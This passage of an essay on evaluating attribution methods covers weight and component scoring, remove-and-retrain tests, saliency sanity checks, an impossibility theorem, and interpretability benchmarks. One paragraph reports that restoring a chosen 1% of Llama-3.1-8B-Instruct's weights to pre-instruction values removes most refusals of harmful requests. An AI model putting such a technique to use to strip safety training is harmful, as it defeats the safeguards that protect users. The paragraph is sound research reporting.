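Every component starts with a score of 0. Each training step then works as follows:

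1. The program picks a random number k and a random pair of prompts with different answers.
2. It adds the same constant to all the scores and squashes the results to weights between 0 and 1, choosing the constant so that the weights add up to k.
3. It runs the model on the first prompt. A component with weight α passes on α times its own value plus (1 − α) times its value on the second prompt.
4. It measures how well the model still gives the answer to the first prompt, and changes the scores in the direction that improves this.

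The language model's own weights stay fixed. Because many components change at once, the scores can reflect dependencies between components that patching them one at a time does not capture. Arora and colleagues prove that after a single step of ordinary gradient descent, the expected scores are a form of integrated gradients, shifted by a constant. Further training can move the scores away from this form.

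A ranking can't fully describe redundancy. If p and q are interchangeable, their scores should tie in both the AND and the OR case, even though keeping the output requires both neurons in AND and only one in OR.

The method came first on the public leaderboard of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, with an average score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the next entry. The score measures the share of the model's preference for the right answer that remains when only some components are kept, averaged over different numbers of components. A group that exactly reproduced the model's preference at every size would score about 1, so a score of 5.6 means that the chosen components produce a much stronger preference for the right answer than the whole model does. This is probably because the method ranks components that oppose the right answer last. The ranking is useful for finding what supports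 an answer, but it does not accurately describe how the full model arrived at its preference.

Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the score has no upper limit and gives little weight to small groups of components, so they add a second measure. It checks only whether the right answer still scores higher than the wrong one, and it gives small groups more weight. On this measure, their method either beats integrated gradients or does slightly worse, depending on the type of component. So its advantage is much smaller when the aim is to find a few components that preserve the answer.

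They also applied the method to a model's weights. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refuses most harmful requests, but the version before instruction training does not. They scored groups of weights by how much restoring their earlier values reduced refusals. Restoring 1% of the weights, chosen this way, raised the model's score for helping with harmful requests from 2.6 to 84.0 out of 100, and lowered its school mathematics score only from 81.0 to 79.5 and its score for following instructions from 74.7 to 71.7. When they chose the weights with a version of integrated gradients instead, the score for harmful help rose only to 59.5, and the score for following instructions fell to 47.5.

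The experiment changes those weights and measures the result, so it is direct evidence that changing them is enough to remove most refusals. It doesn't show that refusal depends on those weights alone, since restoring a different 1% might work as well.

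## Testing whether attributions match causal effects

Restoring a language model's old weights directly tests a ranking of those weights. Tests of attributions to inputs follow the same idea, but their results are harder to interpret. Suppose the heatmap for a photograph of a boat highlights the water. The network may rely on the water, in which case the map is right and the network is at fault, or the method may have produced a wrong map. Covering the water may not settle the question, because the network may react to the strange new picture rather than to the missing water. There is also no known correct map to compare with. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that people who already knew what mattered to a network would not need to estimate it.

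### Deleting the highest-scoring inputs

A common test replaces the inputs that have the highest attributions with a neutral value and runs the network again. If the attributions are good, performance should drop quickly. Like occlusion, this produces pictures unlike the training data, and Hooker and colleagues measured how much this affects accuracy. Their image classifier was right 76.68% of the time on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on pictures modified in this way still reached 63.53%. The modified pictures therefore kept enough information to classify most of them, and most of the fall happened because the original network had not been trained on such pictures.

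Hooker and colleagues concluded that the test needs retraining, and called their version ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute attributions for every picture in the training and test sets.
2. Replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of each picture's pixels with the average colour.
3. Train five new networks from scratch on the altered pictures and record their accuracy.
4. Do the same with a random ranking and with an edge detector, neither of which uses the network.

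On three photograph datasets, gradients, integrated gradients and guided back-propagation did no better than the random ranking. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better. Both make 15 noisy copies of the picture and compute an attribution for each. SmoothGrad-Squared then averages the squares of the attributions, and VarGrad takes their variance. Classic SmoothGrad, which averages without squaring, did worse than a single attribution.

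Retraining changes what the test measures, which weakens these results as evidence against the basic methods. Suppose again that the network is f = x1 and that x2 always equals x1. The correct attribution gives everything to x1. If we delete x1 and retrain, the new network uses x2 and loses no accuracy, so the correct attribution looks worthless. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one that produced the attributions, and that accuracy may not drop until every copy of some redundant information has been deleted. They test several levels of deletion partly for that reason.

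Their own demonstration on artificial data shows the difference, though they interpret it another way. Each example has 16 inputs,

x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10

and the label says whether z is positive. Only the first four entries of a are nonzero, so only four inputs carry information about z. Hooker and colleagues ranked the other twelve first, as the worst possible ranking. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they deleted those twelve. With retraining, it held until they reached the informative four, which they count in favour of retraining.

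But η is noise that all the inputs share, and it is much larger than the signal. A linear model fitted to these data will generally use the twelve other inputs to estimate η and subtract it, so deleting them changes the model's output. Plain deletion therefore correctly measured an effect of input neurons on an output neuron. Retraining correctly showed where the data hold information on z, which is not such an effect.

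*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also questions ROAR as a measure of information, reporting a persistent "blurriness bias" in ROAR and in a related test called ROAD. A method's rank in such tests may therefore depend partly on how smooth its attribution maps are.

### Randomising the network and shifting its inputs

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether attributions change when the network does, which is a weaker requirement than matching causal effects. In their first test, they replaced the learned weights with random ones, starting at the output and working down, and compared the maps before and after. In the second, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

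Plain gradients and GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer, changed in both tests. Guided back-propagation maps hardly changed however many layers were randomised, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector. Such maps can't help anyone debug a network, since they would look much the same if the network had learned nothing.

Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. After Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights in several blocks of layers, the outline of a bird was still visible in the attribution map. The correlation between the original and new pixel rankings fell to about zero almost at once, but only when they kept the signs of the attributions. The black baseline partly explains why the outline remained, since it gives every black pixel an attribution of 0 in any network, trained or random. The maps of two very different networks can therefore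 share a visible outline without either being wrong, which is a good reason not to judge maps by eye.

Passing the tests is weak evidence of accuracy. Garson's measure would pass the first one because it depends only on the weights, yet it credits inputs even when the network's output is always 0. Failing is also weaker evidence of inaccuracy than it first seemed, because *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of weight randomisation depend on the data. Its modified test uses pictures of two objects, only one of which determines the label. Plain gradients and guided back-propagation both passed, so the test gave no reason to prefer either. But the counterexample from Sundararajan and colleagues showed that guided back-propagation assigns 0 to some inputs that lower the output, and neither version of the test detects this error.

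Kindermans and colleagues tested input invariance by adding a constant to every input. We can check it on the OR network by adding 1 to both inputs and subtracting 2 from their sum inside the network, which should leave the attributions unchanged. The input (1, 1) becomes (2, 2), and the output is still 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gave each input 1/2 before the shift and gives each 3/2 afterwards, because (0, 0) now corresponds to the original input (−1, −1), where the output is −2.

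If the baseline moves to (1, 1) along with the data, the attributions return to 1/2. A fixed baseline is a practical risk because software often uses zeros by default, but it does not introduce an error into the calculated effect of moving from that baseline to the input.

Testing on a network with known workings makes it easier to tell why an attribution score is wrong. Researchers can write the function down, as with linear models, or simulate the system that produced the data, as Michiels and colleagues did with cells for causal integrated gradients. A wrong score then suggests a fault in the method or in the network's training. However, a method that succeeds on a simple planted mechanism may fail on networks whose mechanisms nobody designed.

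### An impossibility theorem

Usually the user doesn't know the function and has only the scores. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask what such a user can infer. A loan applicant may want to know whether a higher credit score would raise or lower the predicted risk. In general, the user picks one input, looks at values within a distance δ of its actual value, keeps the other inputs fixed, and tries to decide between two possible behaviours of the model, such as "rising" and "falling". The user may apply any rule to the attributions, including a random one. Two numbers describe how well the rule works:

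specificity = lowest probability of answering "rising", over all models that rise in the specified way

sensitivity = lowest probability of answering "falling", over all models that fall in the specified way

The theorem states that for every complete and linear attribution method,

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A user who ignores the attributions and flips a coin gets exactly 1. "Linear" here means that if the model is a sum of single-input functions, each input's attribution must depend only on that input's function. This is narrower than the meaning in the list of axioms. Integrated gradients and the marginal version of SHAP are complete and linear in this sense.

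The proof assumes that the baseline, or at least part of the baseline distribution, lies outside the neighbourhood of interest. It also assumes that the class of possible models contains functions that behave as specified inside the neighbourhood and are piecewise linear outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption if the specified behaviour is itself piecewise linear.

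A model with one input shows how the proof works. Let the actual input be 2, the baseline 0 and the neighbourhood 1.5 to 2.5. These two models connect the listed points by straight lines:

| Input | 0 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising model | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Falling model | 1 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.5 |

With one input, completeness fixes the attribution at f(2) − f(0), which is 1 for both models. Any rule the user applies to the attribution therefore gives the answer "falling" with the same probability p for both. The rule is right about the falling model with probability p and about the rising one with probability 1 − p, and these add up to 1. The lowest probabilities of being right over all falling models and over all rising models therefore can't add up to more than 1.

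We could also change the rising model's output at 0 from 1 to 5 without changing the function near 2. Its attribution would become −3, although the output would still rise around 2. Changing the function far from the actual input can therefore produce any attribution for any local behaviour. For models with more inputs, Bilodeau and colleagues use functions that ignore all inputs but one, and linearity reduces the problem to the one-input case.

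At (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients and the Shapley value give each input 1/2 in both the AND and OR networks. A small decrease in x1 lowers AND's output but leaves OR's unchanged, so no rule that uses only these attributions can distinguish the two networks. Bilodeau and colleagues mention a study of cancer trials in which the researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect. That inference is unsafe because both inputs to XOR have Shapley values of 0 at (1, 1), even though changing either one to 0 changes the output.

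### How much the theorem rules out

The theorem is about inferring a model's behaviour near the input from integrated gradients and SHAP scores. Sarpong and Commey misstate it as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. Integrated gradients and SHAP both satisfy completeness and linearity, and their scores correctly divide the output difference by their own rules.

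The result also describes the worst case, and attributions may be more accurate on trained networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues look at averages too. For models of the form a·xⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution and under a condition on the baseline, the sign of the attribution at x = 1 differs from the sign of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time. By my calculation for n = 2, the attribution's sign is wrong at least 28.6% of the time, which is at best slightly more accurate than always guessing that the slope is negative, a guess that is wrong 30.9% of the time.

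They also tested real networks, ten for each of five tabular data sets and three sets of small images. For 20 examples per data set, they moved one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the output. These measurements showed whether increasing the input raises the output more than decreasing it, and whether the output is unusually sensitive to the input. When attributions were used to answer the same two questions, SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost all cases. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was near chance on images. The image test is hard because each input is a single pixel, which rarely matters much by itself.

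The theorem does not cover gradients because they are not complete. Where the derivative exists, gradients correctly describe the output's sensitivity to the input within a small enough neighbourhood. Complete methods can fail even in that neighbourhood because their scores depend on a distant baseline.

The average causal effect is not complete either, but a single value of it has the same weakness. If the output depends on only one input, the effect at α is f(α) minus the average of f over the input's range, so changing f far from α can change the effect at α by any amount. The whole curve is more informative in this case because it shows exactly where the output rises and falls. With several inputs, the curve averages over the other inputs, and for XOR it is flat. The theorem also doesn't cover conditional Shapley values, although Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result to hold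 for them.

The most useful exception is when the user can run the model. Suppose the question is whether raising one input by up to 0.05 ever changes the output by 0.01, and we know that the output never changes faster than the input. Five evenly spaced trial values are enough. If any point in the range changes the output by 0.01, a trial value lies within 0.005 of it and must change the output by at least 0.005. For ten inputs that may change together, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that perfect specificity and a sensitivity above 90% require about 20,000 runs. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and a good limit on how steeply a network's output can change may be hard to find. Knowing this limit does not make complete and linear attributions reliable, so the advantage comes from running the model.

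### Gradients against interventions in language models

For hidden components, researchers can compare cheap scores with interventions on a large scale. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the paper that introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, rank the connections between a language model's components. They then keep only the highest-ranked connections, patch the rest with activations from a second prompt, and measure

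faithfulness = [m(kept part) − m(nothing kept)] / [m(whole model) − m(nothing kept)]

where m is the model's preference for the right answer over the answer to the second prompt. They repeat this for ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and average the distance between faithfulness and 1. A score of 0 is best. Unlike the leaderboard score that Matryoshka attribution raised to 5.6, this one penalises a selection that performs better than the whole model.

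They also trained a model to do the names task using a known mechanism. For that model, the score is the probability that a connection in the mechanism ranks above one outside it, so 1 is best and 0.5 is chance.

| | GPT-2, names | Qwen-2.5, names | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | Known mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching, one connection at a time | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
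| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Attribution patching averaged over steps between the prompts | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |

The last row averages over five steps, as in integrated gradients. Surprisingly, exact effects gave worse rankings than approximations in three of the four columns. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching suffered because they could only run it on fewer examples. They also note that the effect of removing one connection may not predict the effect of removing many. For example, two connections that can replace each other both have an exact effect of 0. The ranking therefore puts both last, and the test removes them together. Exact scores can be accurate for removing single connections and still do badly in a test that removes many at once.

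The choice of replacement values also mattered. On GPT-2, attribution patching scored 0.03 with activations from the second prompt, which the test itself uses, and 0.29 with average activations. The benchmark gives good evidence that gradient-based scores can find groups of connections that reproduce a behaviour, but it doesn't measure the accuracy of each score. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entrants in a follow-up competition did well by combining several methods and by filtering out components whose contributions were unstable.

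### SHAP and the features of a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a network that splits another network's activations into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. People find these features easier to interpret than neurons. In the second part of their benchmark, Mueller and colleagues found the features no better than ordinary neurons for locating a given concept. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested whether attributions to such features predict the effects of changing the features.

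The experiment used GPT-2 Small, an autoencoder with 32,768 features at the model's seventh layer, and sentences from film reviews. The researchers first trained a probe to tell positive from negative reviews using the features, and calculated attributions for the probe's output. A linear probe was right 76.1% of the time, and a small neural network 73.5%. They then intervened in the language model by setting a feature to 0 (ablation) or adding to it (steering), and recorded the change in the score of "wonderful" minus the score of "awful" as the next word. The table shows the rank correlations between attributions and effects when they steered each of 116 features at the last word-piece of the sentence.

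| | Size of the effect | Direction of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe: SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient × input | 0.26* | −0.05 |
| Linear probe: its weights | 0.10 | 0.41* |
| Neural probe: SHAP | 0.28* | −0.16 |
| Neural probe: integrated gradients | 0.28* | −0.05 |
| Neural probe: gradient × input | 0.20 | −0.03 |

An asterisk marks results that remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. The three methods share a row because they are identical for a linear model. For the neural probe, the methods agreed with one another (0.42 to 0.80) much better than with the measured effects. Xie and Al-Moubayed rightly conclude that agreement between methods is no evidence that they identify causes.

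The low correlations are weaker evidence against SHAP itself, because the attributions explain the probe, while the interventions measure GPT-2's choice of the next word. A feature can matter to one and not to the other, so even a perfect explanation of the probe could fail this test. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this design deliberately because they wanted to know about the language model.

The result for direction has an even simpler explanation. For the linear probe, the score of a feature with weight w is

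w × (its average in the 2,000 test sentences − its average in 100 background sentences)

Both sets of sentences are random samples from the same collection, so the difference is zero apart from sampling error. Its sign is largely due to chance, so there is little reason to expect such a score to predict a direction. The probe's weights, which keep their signs, did predict the direction.

SHAP values for individual sentences avoid this averaging. Among the features active in a sentence, these values had a correlation with the direction of ablation effects of 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the neural one. Both correlations are small, but the averaged scores did worse, with correlations of −0.31 and −0.44. The individual values were no better than the averaged scores at predicting the size of the effect once Xie and Al-Moubayed left out inactive features, which ablation can't affect.

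Xie and Al-Moubayed also checked whether their test could detect a true effect. They either deleted the only emotional word from a sentence or added a phrase such as "it was" followed by an emotional word. GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction in 77% of the deletions and 70% of the additions. After an addition, a feature that had changed ranked above one that had not with a probability of 0.79. After a deletion, the probability was 0.52, close to chance. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. Still, the check shows that the test can detect a true effect, so poor results elsewhere are not simply due to an insensitive measure.

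### What to fix before the test

Even with a known function, the "true effect" of an input depends on the experiment. For x1 in the OR network at (1, 1), there are several correct answers:

| Change to x1 | Value of x2 | Drop in output | Score that matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny decrease | 1 | 0 | Gradient |
| Set to 0 | 1 | 0 | Occlusion |
| Set to 0 | fair coin flip | 1/2 | Shapley value with baseline (0, 0), LIME with equal weights |
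| Set to 0 | 0 | 1 | Effect of x1 alone |

A test that leaves x2 at 1 would rate occlusion as perfect and the Shapley value as off by 1/2. A test that sets x2 by a coin flip would rate the Shapley value as perfect and occlusion as off by 1/2, though neither method is computed incorrectly. Sarpong and Commey want every published attribution to state the choices behind it, such as the baseline, the path and the meaning of an absent input. A test also depends on choices, such as how to set x2, and whoever runs it should make them before seeing the scores.

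A tester first has to specify which variable the intervention changes, to what value and where. When Xie and Al-Moubayed steered features at every position in the sentence instead of only the last, SHAP's correlation with the size of the effect for the neural probe fell from 0.28 to 0.21 and was no longer significant. The tester also has to specify whether the other inputs keep their values, vary as they do in the data or respond to the change. Each option favours a different definition of attribution.

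The count of changed labels in Chattopadhyay and colleagues' test of a recurrent network showed that the output must be chosen with the same care. The attribution should explain the same output that the test measures, unless the test is meant to check whether the attribution also holds for a different output.

Finally, researchers need to state which population of inputs or components the test covers. In one random draw of 20 features, Xie and Al-Moubayed found a correlation of −0.08 between SHAP values for the linear probe and the size of the steering effect. The average correlation over ten such draws was 0.26. A researcher who chose a draw after seeing the results could have reported either a failure or a modest success.
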